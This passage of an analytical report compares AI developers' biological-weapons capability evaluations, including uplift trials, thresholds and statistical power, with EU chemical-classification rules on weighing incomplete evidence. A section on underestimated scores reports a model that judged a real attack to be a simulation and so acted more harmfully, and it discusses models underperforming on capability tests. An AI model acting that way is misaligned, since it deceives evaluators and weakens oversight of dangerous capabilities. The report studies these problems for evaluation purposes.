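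No model could have reached the upper threshold of 5 times in this trial, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score would have been only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic's alternative threshold was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two groups' scores, it was also out of reach, because the difference could not exceed 0.75. Anthropic could use the trial to rule out the capability or leave the question open, but hardly to establish that a model had it.

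Anthropic set a harder task for Claude Mythos Preview. PhD biologists with no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a full protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would guarantee failure. According to Anthropic, the 12 people using the new model averaged 4.3 of these critical failures, and the 10 using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. In an earlier trial, though, 10 people using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, which would mean the older model helped more than its successor. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days and the later groups had three, and Anthropic thought such differences might explain some of the results. In trials this small, differences between models can easily come from the schedule or from who signed up.

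Nobody in any group wrote a complete protocol. Anthropic's threshold for a notable result was an average below 1.8 critical failures, and the model was well short of it. Even with a perfect protocol, the biologists would still have had difficult laboratory work to do.

### What counts as significant help

Better measurements would not have settled every case, because the thresholds were open to interpretation. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" capable groups cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic admitted that on a very literal reading, this model and many others already gave significant help by making such people more productive. It had meant help closer to round-the-clock access to a world-leading expert, and it expected to revise the threshold's wording.

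By June 2026 it had done so. Under the new version, the question is whether a model can stand in for the scarce specialists whose absence is the main barrier to developing novel weapons. That question is clearer, and the company had a relevant exercise. Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled in using language models, and gave each pair 16 hours with Claude Mythos 5 to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders thought the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

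Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It then repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1, a somewhat more capable model, with two specialist pairs and three generalist ones. Anthropic reported that the specialists did slightly better this time, although the best generalist pair beat one of the specialist pairs on every measure. With five or six teams, one unusually good pair can decide which group does better. And since every team had the model, the exercise could show whether specialists still outperformed generalists, but not how much the model had helped any team.

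### In the laboratory

A written plan leaves out the hands-on part of the work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many had thought, and co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio.

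*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) almost certainly reports the results of that study, since both organisations funded the work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless. Half the participants had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The people judging the results didn't know which participants had used the models.

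The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters or more than doubling them.

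The tasks were harder than anyone had expected, and too few people succeeded for the trial to work as planned. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, a difference that a trial of 150 people would probably have detected.

When few participants succeed, a small trial can easily miss a real effect. Suppose 20 novices work with a model and 20 without, and the model doubles the chance of success from 10% to 20%. On average, two people in the control group and four in the model group will succeed, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If one person in the control group succeeds, at least six in the model group must succeed for the usual test (Fisher's exact test, one-sided, at the 5% level) to count the difference as significant. Over all possible outcomes, the trial has about an 11% chance of detecting the doubling. About a quarter of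 the time, the model group will do no better than the control group. Researchers would need roughly 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

Statisticians call this chance of detecting a real effect the trial's power. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (from a 6.6% success rate to about 12%) and 73% power to detect a tripling. A developer that reads "no significant difference" in a trial like this as "no uplift" would be making a serious mistake, and the mistake always favours the lower tier.

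The rest of the data suggested a modest benefit. Among people with AI models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They put the probability of any improvement at 85.5%. But they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance.

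The top of that interval, 2.62, is only loosely comparable to the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, so it doesn't show that Claude Opus 4 should have stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic's figure was for scores on a written plan, while the 1.42 is for success at an average laboratory task with whichever models the participants chose. Hong and colleagues also warned against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Still, their study is the best evidence available on what novices can do in the laboratory with mid-2025 models, and it suggests that the models help much less than the exam scores imply.

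Novices gain far more from AI models on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 10 novices without scientific training and 47 with it worked through eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks. Those with AI models were an estimated 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but less accurate than the models working alone.

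The laboratory trial suggests some reasons for the gap. Models often gave the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and beginners couldn't tell. Forty per cent of the people given models never uploaded a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. These results partly reflect the models of 2025 and partly the novices, who had received four hours of training in using them. A more practised user might have got much more out of the same models.

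### Real misuse

All of these trials relied on volunteers who had no wish to hurt anyone. Developers also watch what people try to do with released models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including biological misuse. The Florida radio station WDBO reported that unnamed actors had tried to use the company's models for research that could have led to biological weapons, and that someone had asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* made the stronger claim that scientific researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons".

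A threshold concerns whether people succeed, which is very different here from whether they try. Cases like these have no control group. Because Anthropic stepped in, nobody knows how far the users would have got or whether a search engine would have helped them as much. The company also can't count the attempts it missed. The cases do show that some people want this kind of help, which bears more on the risk than on the hazard.

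### Scores that may be too low

A low score rules out a capability only if the testers got the model to perform at its best. While SecureBio was running two of its tests on ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, the product apparently changed. It stopped running long chains of searches and calculations and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below those of an older model. SecureBio noticed the problem, but it might have recorded a subtler one as a lack of ability.

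Test results can also depend on budget, because models often do better on hard problems when more is spent on running them. One task that Anthropic uses for its higher threshold is designing RNA sequences. Human competitors get two to three hours, while the model gets two hours and a million tokens (the word fragments that models process). *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* prices those tokens at $50 and estimates that the humans had 2 to 10 times the resources. The reviewers wanted Anthropic to raise the model's budget or to show how its score changes with spending.

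How testers combine repeated attempts can change the score just as much. On a set of unusual biology questions, Claude Opus 4 averaged 45%, but scored 81% when testers took its best answer from 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker would not know which of the 30 answers was right. That is reasonable for a novice, but less so for someone with a laboratory, who can try several answers and see what works.

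Tests can also overstate a model's capability. A model that can browse the web may find the answer to a question instead of working it out. Anthropic found that models could do well on some of its computational biology tasks by recalling or looking up published results.

A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar quotes the company's account of an incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The model recognised that publishing a piece of software would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". The suspicion was wrong, and it made the model more willing to do harm. In a capability test, the worry is that a model might instead hold back, because evaluators can't tell from a low score whether it was unable or unwilling to do the task.

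Anthropic has seen something a little like this in its biology tests, many of which use versions of a model without the safety training. The version of Claude Mythos 5 it used still considered refusing, or underperformed, on a small fraction of tasks. Anthropic did not think this affected its conclusions, and it probably didn't, given how small the fraction was. But it means that removing the safety training does not guarantee that a model will perform as well as it can.

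### Results that arrive late

Better trials tend to take longer. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial, and participants got access to them partway through. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 by the time of publication. Anthropic cited these delays as one of the main reasons the laboratory evidence "remains ambiguous".

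The delay weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If mid-2025 models had clearly helped novices make a virus, it would be fair to assume their successors could help at least as much. A finding that they did not help would be little evidence that stronger models released since can't help either. So a developer that hopes to rule out a capability needs new trials for each generation of models, and it has the least time to run those trials.

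Anthropic wrote that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the stricter safeguards are in place. It was first unable to determine whether a model had crossed the lower weapons threshold with Claude Opus 4. More than a year later, it still found this "difficult to say with full confidence" for Claude Mythos 5.1.

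## How do chemical regulators weigh incomplete or conflicting evidence?

EU law includes written instructions for classifiers on how to combine conflicting studies of a chemical. REACH Online's *The role and application of expert judgement and weight of evidence determination* reproduces these instructions, which are five short paragraphs in Annex I to the CLP Regulation. They leave a lot to expert judgement, and three official bodies recently used largely the same studies to reach three different conclusions about whether talc causes cancer. But they settle some questions that AI developers have mostly decided case by case, including whether a reassuring result can cancel an alarming one.

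### The rules in CLP

Chemical classifiers use a weight-of-evidence approach when they cannot apply the criteria directly to the information they have, or when they have no test data on a mixture and must rely on its ingredients or on similar mixtures. For a flammable liquid, they can instead measure the lowest temperature at which its vapour will ignite and compare that with the limits for each category. Judging whether a substance causes cancer in people nearly always requires weighing evidence, because no single measurement settles the question.

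CLP lists many kinds of evidence for classifiers to weigh, including tests on cells, animal studies, read-across from similar chemicals, computer predictions from chemical structure, workplace records, accident databases, epidemiological and clinical studies, and well-documented case reports. No type of evidence is too weak to include, but classifiers give poor studies less weight.

Classifiers must combine positive and negative results in "a single weight of evidence determination". This guards against considering only the positive studies, which could make almost any substance seem dangerous. It also guards against dismissing each positive study for its own flaw without noticing that several studies with different flaws reached the same conclusion.

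If human and animal findings conflict, good human data generally take precedence. But even a well-run study of people may have too few subjects to detect a rare but serious effect, so under CLP, positive results from sound animal studies "are not necessarily negated by the lack of positive human experience". The classifier has to compare the quality and statistical power of both sets of studies.

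Suppose researchers follow a group of workers exposed to a substance, and expect ten lung cancer deaths in the group even without the exposure. At the usual 5% level, the excess is statistically significant only if there are at least 16 deaths. The chance of seeing that many is about 84% if the substance doubles the risk, but only 24% if it raises the risk by 30%. A negative result is therefore decent evidence against a doubling but very weak evidence against a 30% increase, which would still matter a great deal if millions of people used the substance.

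The white pigment titanium dioxide shows how the rule works. In 2017 ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) concluded that it met the criteria for a suspected carcinogen when inhaled, according to ECHA's *titanium dioxide proposed to be classified as suspected of causing cancer* (2017). Manufacturers objected that 50 years of data on more than 24,000 workers showed no link with cancer, and that the effect had appeared only in rats, as CHEManager's *ECHA Labels TiO2 a Category 2 Carcinogen* reported. RAC concluded that the pigment belonged in a cancer category despite the worker data, but found too little evidence for the more severe category that France had proposed.

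The last of the five paragraphs covers how a substance produces its effect, or its mechanism. Some chemicals cause kidney tumours in male rats by binding to a protein that people don't make, so those tumours are weak evidence of a risk to people. If robust data raise doubts about whether an effect is relevant to humans, a lower class may be appropriate. If scientific evidence shows that the mechanism is not relevant to humans, the classifier should not classify the substance for that effect at all, but an unexplained possibility that rats differ from people is not enough to remove a class.

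### Known, presumed and suspected carcinogens

*Carcinogens, Germ Cell Mutagens, Reproductive Toxicants* (2025), a guide from France's national research centre (CNRS), sets out the EU's three categories of carcinogen. Category 1A is for substances known to cause cancer in people, based largely on human evidence. Category 1B is for substances presumed to cause cancer in people, based largely on animal evidence. Category 2 is for suspected carcinogens, where the evidence is not convincing enough for 1A or 1B. Products in 1A and 1B carry the same warning, "May cause cancer".

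The categories depend on two grades of evidence with fixed definitions. Human evidence is *sufficient* if studies establish a causal relationship and rule out chance, bias and confounding (other differences between the groups) with reasonable confidence. It is *limited* if a causal explanation is credible but the studies cannot rule out chance, bias or confounding.

Animal evidence is sufficient if a substance causes malignant tumours, or a suitable combination of benign and malignant ones, in two species or in two independent studies of one species. One well-conducted study can be enough if both sexes develop tumours. A single study in one sex might be enough if the tumours are unusual in number, type, site or age at onset. The evidence counts as limited if, for example, it comes from a single experiment, the tumours are all benign, or there are unresolved doubts about the study's design.

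Sufficient evidence from animals leads to Category 1B, and limited evidence from either people or animals can lead to Category 2. Limited evidence from both can justify 1B, case by case, under a provision quoted in HSE's *Agency technical report on the classification and labelling of talc* (2026).

Classifiers then adjust for other factors, such as whether tumours appeared in several organs and whether the dose was toxic enough to cause them indirectly. Under the criteria CNRS reproduces, classifiers generally need more complete information to lower the level of concern than to raise it. They should therefore give little weight to a mitigating factor when they are unsure whether it applies.

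The rules for substances that cause inherited mutations come even closer to a precautionary designation. Category 1B covers substances "to be regarded as if they induce heritable mutations" in people. Epidemiological evidence has never put a substance in 1A, according to the Health Council of the Netherlands' *Guideline for the classification of carcinogenic substances* (2023), because inherited diseases mostly have unknown causes and vary between populations. Regulators therefore use the "as if" category in place of proof in humans. The wording resembles Anthropic's "as though" default, but a mutagen needs positive test results to be placed in 1B, and Anthropic's rule did not require any.

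### Strength of evidence and potency

A carcinogen category grades the strength of the evidence that a substance causes cancer, not how dangerous the substance is. A weak carcinogen belongs in Category 1A if excellent human studies show that it causes cancer, while a powerful one that scientists have barely studied may be in Category 2 or have no category.

Acute toxicity categories grade potency instead. The smaller the dose that kills, the more severe the category. The 2017 draft of ECHA's *Guidance on the Application of the CLP Criteria* describes subcategories for substances that cause allergies as based on potency too.

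AI capability thresholds resemble the acute toxicity categories because they rank how much help a model could give and to whom. The tiers do not separately grade the strength of the evidence. A developer may assign ASL-3 because it found the capability or because it could not rule it out, and a reader has to check the announcement to learn which.

Grading the evidence also has drawbacks. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/707* (2023) added a class for endocrine disruptors, which harm health by interfering with hormones, and split it into "known or presumed" and "suspected". But for substances that are toxic, persist in the environment and build up in living things, the European Commission decided against further categories based on weaker screening data because it expected these categories to cause overclassification.

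### How much one positive study should count

A simpler rule would be to classify any substance with one sound positive study. It would be easy to check, and it would stop a company from using several reassuring studies to outweigh an unfavourable one. It would also account for how much animal studies miss. With 50 animals in each group and no tumours among the unexposed animals, at least five exposed animals, a tenth of the group, must develop tumours to pass the usual one-sided 5% test. A study of this size would almost never detect a chemical that gave cancer to one in a thousand, which would be a public health disaster in people.

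One reason to distrust a single positive result is that toxicologists use high doses, which can injure tissue so badly that the injury itself causes tumours. Another is that positive results can arise by chance. Suppose pathologists compare ten organs in male and female rats and mice, which makes 40 comparisons, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. About 87% of harmless substances would then show at least one "significant" increase in tumours. The real figure is lower, because many tumours are so rare in unexposed animals that chance seldom produces enough of them to be significant. But a rule that required only one positive study would still classify some harmless substances as carcinogens.

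CLP avoids much of this argument by having a middle category. One good positive animal study usually counts as limited evidence, and the Health Council of the Netherlands lists such a study among the standard reasons for Category 2. The study therefore affects classification but counts for less than a replicated result. For inherited mutations, a single well-conducted test can support classification only if its result is "clear and unambiguously positive".

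### The IARC groups

CLP takes its definitions of sufficient and limited evidence from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization. IARC also classifies substances, but its classifications do not themselves impose legal duties. In the preamble to its monographs, IARC (2019) explains how its working groups combine evidence from people, animals and mechanisms.

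The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) usually requires sufficient human evidence to place a substance in Group 1, carcinogenic to humans. Group 2A, probably carcinogenic, generally requires two of three findings: limited human evidence, sufficient animal evidence, and strong evidence that the substance behaves as carcinogens do. At least one of the two must involve exposed people or human cells or tissues. Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic, generally requires only one of the three findings. "Probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning. Most other substances go into Group 3, "not classifiable", which IARC stresses is not a finding of safety.

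IARC assesses evidence on mechanism using ten "key characteristics" of carcinogens, such as damaging DNA, causing chronic inflammation or suppressing the immune system. Some are more informative than others. Many harmless substances also cause oxidative stress, a form of chemical damage to cells, so IARC treats that characteristic with caution when it appears alone.

Mechanistic evidence has played a growing role in IARC's evaluations since 1991, according to the agency. IARC can place a substance in Group 1 without sufficient evidence of cancer in people if there is strong evidence that it shows key characteristics of carcinogens in exposed people and sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals. The agency relies more on mechanistic evidence partly because researchers are running fewer conventional animal studies as alternatives develop, as its *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend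 an Update to the Preamble* (2019) noted.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) considers evidence about how a substance might cause cancer, but that evidence alone generally supports only a classification of "possibly carcinogenic". Exam scores are similarly indirect evidence of an AI model's dangerous capabilities.

IARC also grades evidence that an agent does not cause cancer. To conclude that human studies suggest a lack of carcinogenicity, a working group needs several high-quality studies that cover the full range of known exposures, agree with each other and have narrow confidence intervals. Because cancer can take more than 20 years to appear, studies that follow people for much less than about 30 years don't qualify. The conclusion applies only to the cancers, populations and exposures in those studies. Similarly, a developer's reassuring tests of an AI model apply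 only to the users and tools they covered.

### Read-across

Under CLP, a classifier can use tumour data from a structurally similar substance to place a substance that has no tumour data of its own in any of the three carcinogen categories, including 1A. The classifier also needs substantial support from other important factors, such as evidence that the body breaks both substances down into the same significant products. The criteria give dyes related to benzidine as an example.

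The Health Council of the Netherlands asks for "a robust and transparent argument" in every case. Supporting evidence can include how the body absorbs and processes the substances, their physical and chemical properties, or their tendency to cause mutations. IARC looks beyond chemical structure and can put a substance in Group 2A solely because strong mechanistic evidence places it in the same class as a known or probable carcinogen.

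Read-across fails when two substances are similar in ways that don't determine their toxicity. The alcohols methanol and ethanol have similar structures, but the body turns methanol into formic acid, which can cause blindness. Someone who had tested only ethanol would badly underestimate methanol's toxicity. The physical form of a substance can matter as much as its formula. When Dutch officials proposed a cancer category for talc, they added a note that suppliers selling it as fine fibres must assess whether a higher category applies.

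OpenAI made a similar inference when it used biology results as indicators of ChatGPT agent's ability to help with chemical weapons. Under the chemical rules, it would have had to explain which shared abilities justified the inference. Reading across from one model to its successor is probably easier to justify, since developers can run the same tests on both, but the inference would no longer hold if the successor had a new ability.

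### Talc

Manufacturers use talc in paper, coatings, rubber, ceramics, medicines and cosmetics. The Netherlands proposed classifying it as a suspected carcinogen, Category 2. RAC chose Category 1B in September 2024, which began the process of banning talc from cosmetics in the EU, according to HBW Insight's *EU’s Risk Assessment Committee Adopts Opinion Classifying Talc As 1B Carcinogen*. In January 2026 HSE concluded that talc should not be classified as a carcinogen in Great Britain. All three assessed talc without asbestos, a potent carcinogen that often occurs in the same deposits, and agreed that repeatedly breathing talc damages the lungs.

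The main animal evidence is a 1993 study by the US National Toxicology Program. Rats and mice breathed talc dust for six hours a day, five days a week, at 6 or 18 milligrams per cubic metre. Among female rats at the higher dose, 13 of 50 developed lung tumours, compared with one of 50 unexposed females. Five of the 13 had malignant tumours. Only one of 50 male rats at that dose developed a lung tumour, and exposed mice had no more lung tumours than unexposed mice. RAC thought the mice were a poor test because this strain often develops lung tumours even without exposure.

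RAC concluded that talc had unambiguously caused the tumours in female rats. Their relevance to people depends partly on whether they resulted from "lung overload". If a rat breathes in so much dust that its lungs cannot clear it, the resulting inflammation may lead to tumours even if the dust has no special toxicity. RAC doubted that overload explained the results, because males had more talc in their lungs than females but didn't get the tumours, and inflammation appeared at six months even at the lower dose. HSE pointed out that the tumours occurred only at the highest dose, along with scarring and poor lung function, as would be expected from overload.

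RAC and HSE both accepted that the study could not show whether overload had occurred. RAC still treated the tumours as relevant, while HSE used the possibility of overload as one reason to discount them. RAC's approach fits the criteria better, because lowering concern is supposed to require more complete information. Unresolved doubt might justify Category 2 instead of 1B, but it is a poor reason for assigning no category.

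HSE put more weight on the length of the study. The females breathed talc for 122 weeks instead of the usual 104 or so, and the first malignant lung tumour appeared on day 828, after a standard study would have ended. HSE called the scientific basis for the extension unclear, although its report quotes the researchers' explanation that 80% of the rats' lung tumours in an earlier study of diesel exhaust had appeared after two years. The unexposed females were studied for just as long and only one developed a lung tumour, so old age alone doesn't explain the difference.

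Exposed rats also had more adrenal tumours. In males, the rate was 79% at the higher dose, compared with 53% without any talc. RAC gave these tumours little weight and HSE gave them none, which seems reasonable when more than half of the unexposed males had them too.

The human evidence on lung cancer is mostly negative. RAC and HSE agreed that the studies of talc workers did not suggest a link. RAC noted that the studies of miners and millers covered only a few hundred exposed workers each and compared them with the general population, which is on average less healthy than workers. By the reasoning in CLP, such studies are too weak to outweigh a sound animal result, though they make a large effect less likely.

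Studies conflict on whether using talc in the genital area is linked to ovarian cancer. Researchers who asked women with and without the disease about past talc use mostly found a higher risk among users. Three analyses that pooled such studies put the increase at 20–30%. Four studies that recorded talc use first and then followed the women did not individually find a link. When other researchers pooled those four, they found a slightly higher risk among women with open reproductive tracts, through which talc could in principle reach the ovaries.

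RAC graded this as limited evidence, because it found a causal explanation credible but could not rule out bias and confounding. HSE called it "very limited". Women with cancer may remember their talc use differently from healthy women, and older products often contained asbestos. HSE noted that inspectors were still finding asbestos in some talc cosmetics in 2019. One pooled analysis partly answers the asbestos objection, since it found no lower risk from talc use after the 1970s and 1980s than from earlier use. HSE's doubts about the human studies are still the strongest part of its case.

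Once RAC had graded the human evidence as limited, it could choose Category 1B even if the animal evidence was also only limited. HSE acknowledged that tumours in one sex of one species could support Category 2, but decided that the evidence as a whole was too weak for any cancer category. Of the three outcomes, Category 2 seems the easiest to defend. Category 1B would rely heavily on human studies that have serious problems, but a large increase in tumours over a concurrent control group is the kind of result Category 2 is meant to cover.

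IARC (2024) put talc in Group 2A after finding limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals and strong evidence on mechanism, including in human cells. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to IARC monographs evaluating the carcinogenicity of talc* (2024), the epidemiologist Paul Pharoah complained that the upgrade seemed to rest mainly on laboratory data about mechanisms and that the human evidence was extremely weak. Under IARC's rules, though, the human and animal grades are enough for 2A without the mechanistic evidence. Talc would stay in 2A if IARC lowered any one of the three grades by a step, so at least two grades would have to be wrong for the classification to change.

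### Can outsiders check expert judgement?

The main criticism of weight of evidence is that experts may reach a view first and then choose weights to fit it. Talc makes this a fair concern, because competent experts read largely the same studies and came to conclusions ranging from "presumed to cause cancer" to no cancer category at all. The Food Packaging Forum's *ECHA updates CLP guidance to include endocrine disruption* reported in 2024 that an expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, was also divided over how to identify endocrine disruptors.

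Defenders reply that structured methods and published reasons reduce the problem. The Health Council of the Netherlands grades human and animal evidence separately, then combines the grades using a chart. Its Categories 3 (too little data) and 4 (probably not carcinogenic) are not EU categories.

| Animal evidence | Human evidence sufficient | Human evidence limited | Human evidence inadequate | Human evidence suggests no effect |
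|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 1A | 1A | 1B | 2 |
| Limited | 1A | 1B | 2 | 3 |
| Inadequate | 1A | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Suggests no effect | 1A | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The chart helps show where the disagreement about talc lies. It assigns Category 1B when the evidence from both humans and animals is limited. If HSE is right that the human evidence hardly counts, that evidence would be graded inadequate and talc would fall into Category 2. An assessor who still graded the animal evidence as limited could leave talc out of the EU categories only by finding that human studies suggest it does *not* cause cancer, which HSE did not claim. The chart doesn't bind HSE, and the Dutch committee itself departs from it when scientific data support doing so, but anyone who reaches a different category has a specific difference to explain.

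A chart can't remove judgement, because people have to design it and assign the grades. On the Dutch chart, a substance with limited human evidence and sufficient animal evidence goes in category 1A, which means a *known* human carcinogen. IARC classifies a substance with the same evidence as *probably* carcinogenic. Applying the Dutch chart to IARC's grades for talc would put talc in a higher category than RAC did.

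Publishing reasons seems to help more. IARC can summarise dissenting interpretations alongside its consensus and indicate how much support each had. ECHA publishes the comments it receives, including one from the European drug industry's association, which wanted assessors to separate asbestos-containing talc from the tested grades used in medicines. Publishing this material lets an outsider see why the experts disagreed about talc, although it didn't bring them to agreement.

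Publishing the reasoning also exposes its weaknesses. HSE listed the CLP factors in a table and noted which ones reduced its concern. It counted the late appearance of the tumours twice, under their progression to malignancy and under the time they took to develop. It also wrote that finding lung tumours in only one organ reduced concern about talc's *potency*, which carcinogen categories do not measure. Nobody outside the agency could have found either problem if HSE had published only its conclusion.

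## What do chemical rules assume when data are missing?

Rules for weighing evidence don't help much when there is hardly any evidence. Somebody still has to choose a class, and chemical law has no single rule about what to assume. Alaranta and Miettinen (2022) describe the EU's waste law and its chemicals law as both resting on the precautionary principle, which lets regulators act against a possible danger before scientists have confirmed it. But the principle doesn't determine what to assume when data are missing. Some EU rules require a company that cannot find out whether something is hazardous to treat it as hazardous, while others leave the substance without a class. Other rules add a safety margin, limit workers' exposure, or assume that the unknown part of a product is like the known part.

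### Treating the unknown as hazardous

Some chemicals are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT), which means they break down slowly, build up in living things and poison them. A company that registers a chemical under REACH has to consider whether it is PBT. In its rules for these assessments, the European Union (2011) acknowledged that the more basic sets of registration data may not support a definite conclusion. If screening tests or other information suggest that a chemical may be PBT, the company has to produce more data. Under ECHA guidance, it can instead decide against further tests and treat the chemical "as if it is a PBT".

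This default applies only when there is some reason for suspicion. If a substance passes its screening, the company doesn't have to take further action, however little else is known about it. The default is also optional. The maker of a low-value product may prefer strict treatment to an expensive study. The regulator then doesn't have to wait for results, but nobody learns whether the substance really is PBT.

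EU waste law has a more binding version. The European Court of Justice's *Criminal proceedings against Alfonso Verlezza* (2019) arose from prosecutions in Italy, where landfill managers, waste companies and the firms that analysed their waste were accused of illegal waste trafficking. The waste came from the mechanical treatment of municipal rubbish. The EU's list of wastes has a pair of "mirror codes" for this material, one for residues that contain dangerous substances and one for all others. According to the prosecution, the accused had run only partial chemical analyses, chosen the non-hazardous code and sent the waste to ordinary landfills.

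Italians disagreed about how much a waste holder has to prove. In 2014 Italy passed a law setting procedures for classifying such waste. Supporters thought it complied with EU guidance, but critics called it a *probatio diabolica*, a demand for proof that nobody can supply. Testing for a hundred substances doesn't rule out the presence of another, so a producer who must show that waste contains nothing hazardous will always have to classify it as hazardous. Italy abolished the procedures in 2017.

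The Court held that the holder must look for the hazardous substances that "may reasonably be found" in the waste, and has no discretion about this. But the law contains no presumption of hazard, and the holder does not have to prove the absence of every hazardous substance. The holder can use information about the process that produced the waste, the original manufacturer's safety data sheets, national databases, or chemical analysis of representative samples. The Court pointed out that EU waste law also takes account of technical feasibility and economic viability, so the law should not impose unreasonable demands.

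The default applies only when the holder has assessed the waste as completely as the circumstances allow and still cannot, in practice, determine whether it is hazardous. The holder must then classify it as hazardous. The Court added that the holder must not have made the assessment impossible through its own conduct.

That last condition is a little puzzling. Hazardous waste needs tracking, special packaging and a specially authorised facility, so holders seem to have little reason to create the ignorance that leads to the more expensive code. The Court may have wanted to stop them from using either code to avoid assessing their waste. It had already said that the hazardous code is appropriate only for waste that has hazardous properties. If that reading is right, the Court ruled out accepting the strict treatment instead of assessing the waste, which is roughly what REACH allows for PBT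 substances.

Two statements in the judgment are also hard to reconcile. The Court first says that precaution requires a hazardous classification only where objective evidence demonstrates the need for one, but later requires that classification where the holder cannot obtain the evidence. The best reading is probably that the first statement applies to waste that someone can assess, and the second to waste that nobody can. A holder could then use the non-hazardous code only after a proper search has found no evidence of a hazard.

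Anthropic's rule of acting "as though" a model had crossed a threshold also applied when tests were inconclusive. But the company could avoid the rule only with strong evidence that the model lacked the capability, which is closer to the proof of absence that the Court declined to require.

### Adding a margin

Often the available studies of a substance used the wrong species or were too short. A regulator can then set a stricter limit by dividing the result by fixed numbers, which toxicologists call uncertainty factors. Suppose the highest dose that does rats no harm is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. An assessor might divide it by ten because people could be more sensitive than rats, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. The acceptable dose for people would then be 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day.

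Such factors multiply, so combining them quickly produces very cautious limits. Suppose two tenfold factors are each fully needed for only one chemical in 20, and the two needs are unrelated. Both are then fully needed for only one chemical in 400. A third tenfold factor, perhaps for a missing long-term study, would bring the total margin to 1,000. An assessor who thinks each factor is reasonable may still set a limit far below what any one of them would produce alone.

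The advantage of a margin over a default of simply "hazardous" or "not hazardous" is that it can shrink as assessors learn more. If they learn what dose has killed people, ECHA's draft guidance on acute toxicity allows them to use that figure directly in the classification, without an uncertainty factor, because they no longer have to guess how people differ from rats.

A margin needs a number to start from, so it cannot be used for a substance that nobody has studied. It also works best if somebody fixes its size beforehand. Anthropic in effect applied a margin when it decided that Claude Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was too close to the limit of 2.8, but readers could not tell how much lower the figure would have had to be to avoid being too close.

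### Assigning an exposure band

Many workers handle chemicals that have no official exposure limit. Lentz, Seaton and colleagues (2019) report in *The NIOSH Occupational Exposure Banding Process for Chemical Risk Management* that the US commercial inventory listed over 85,000 chemicals, while only about 1,000 had an authoritative limit for workers' exposure. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) therefore developed a quicker method, which uses whatever toxicity data exist to place a chemical in one of five bands.

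Each NIOSH band is a range of concentrations in air. For dust, band A allows more than 10 milligrams per cubic metre, and each later band is ten times stricter, down to 0.01 milligrams or less in band E. The band sets how clean the air should be but not how an employer should achieve it. British guidance called COSHH Essentials is more like an AI tier because it recommends what to do, which may be general ventilation, local extraction, enclosing the process or asking an expert. NIOSH's method is voluntary, and employers should still follow any legal limit.

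The method has three stages, which NIOSH also calls tiers. In Tier 1, a user with basic training looks up the chemical's existing hazard codes under the UN classification system. Serious or irreversible effects at fairly low doses put it in band D or E, and reversible effects at higher doses put it in band C. The user cannot assign band A or B at this stage because the codes contain too little information to justify such loose limits. A chemical with mild hazard codes therefore goes into band C, even if it later turns out to belong in band A.

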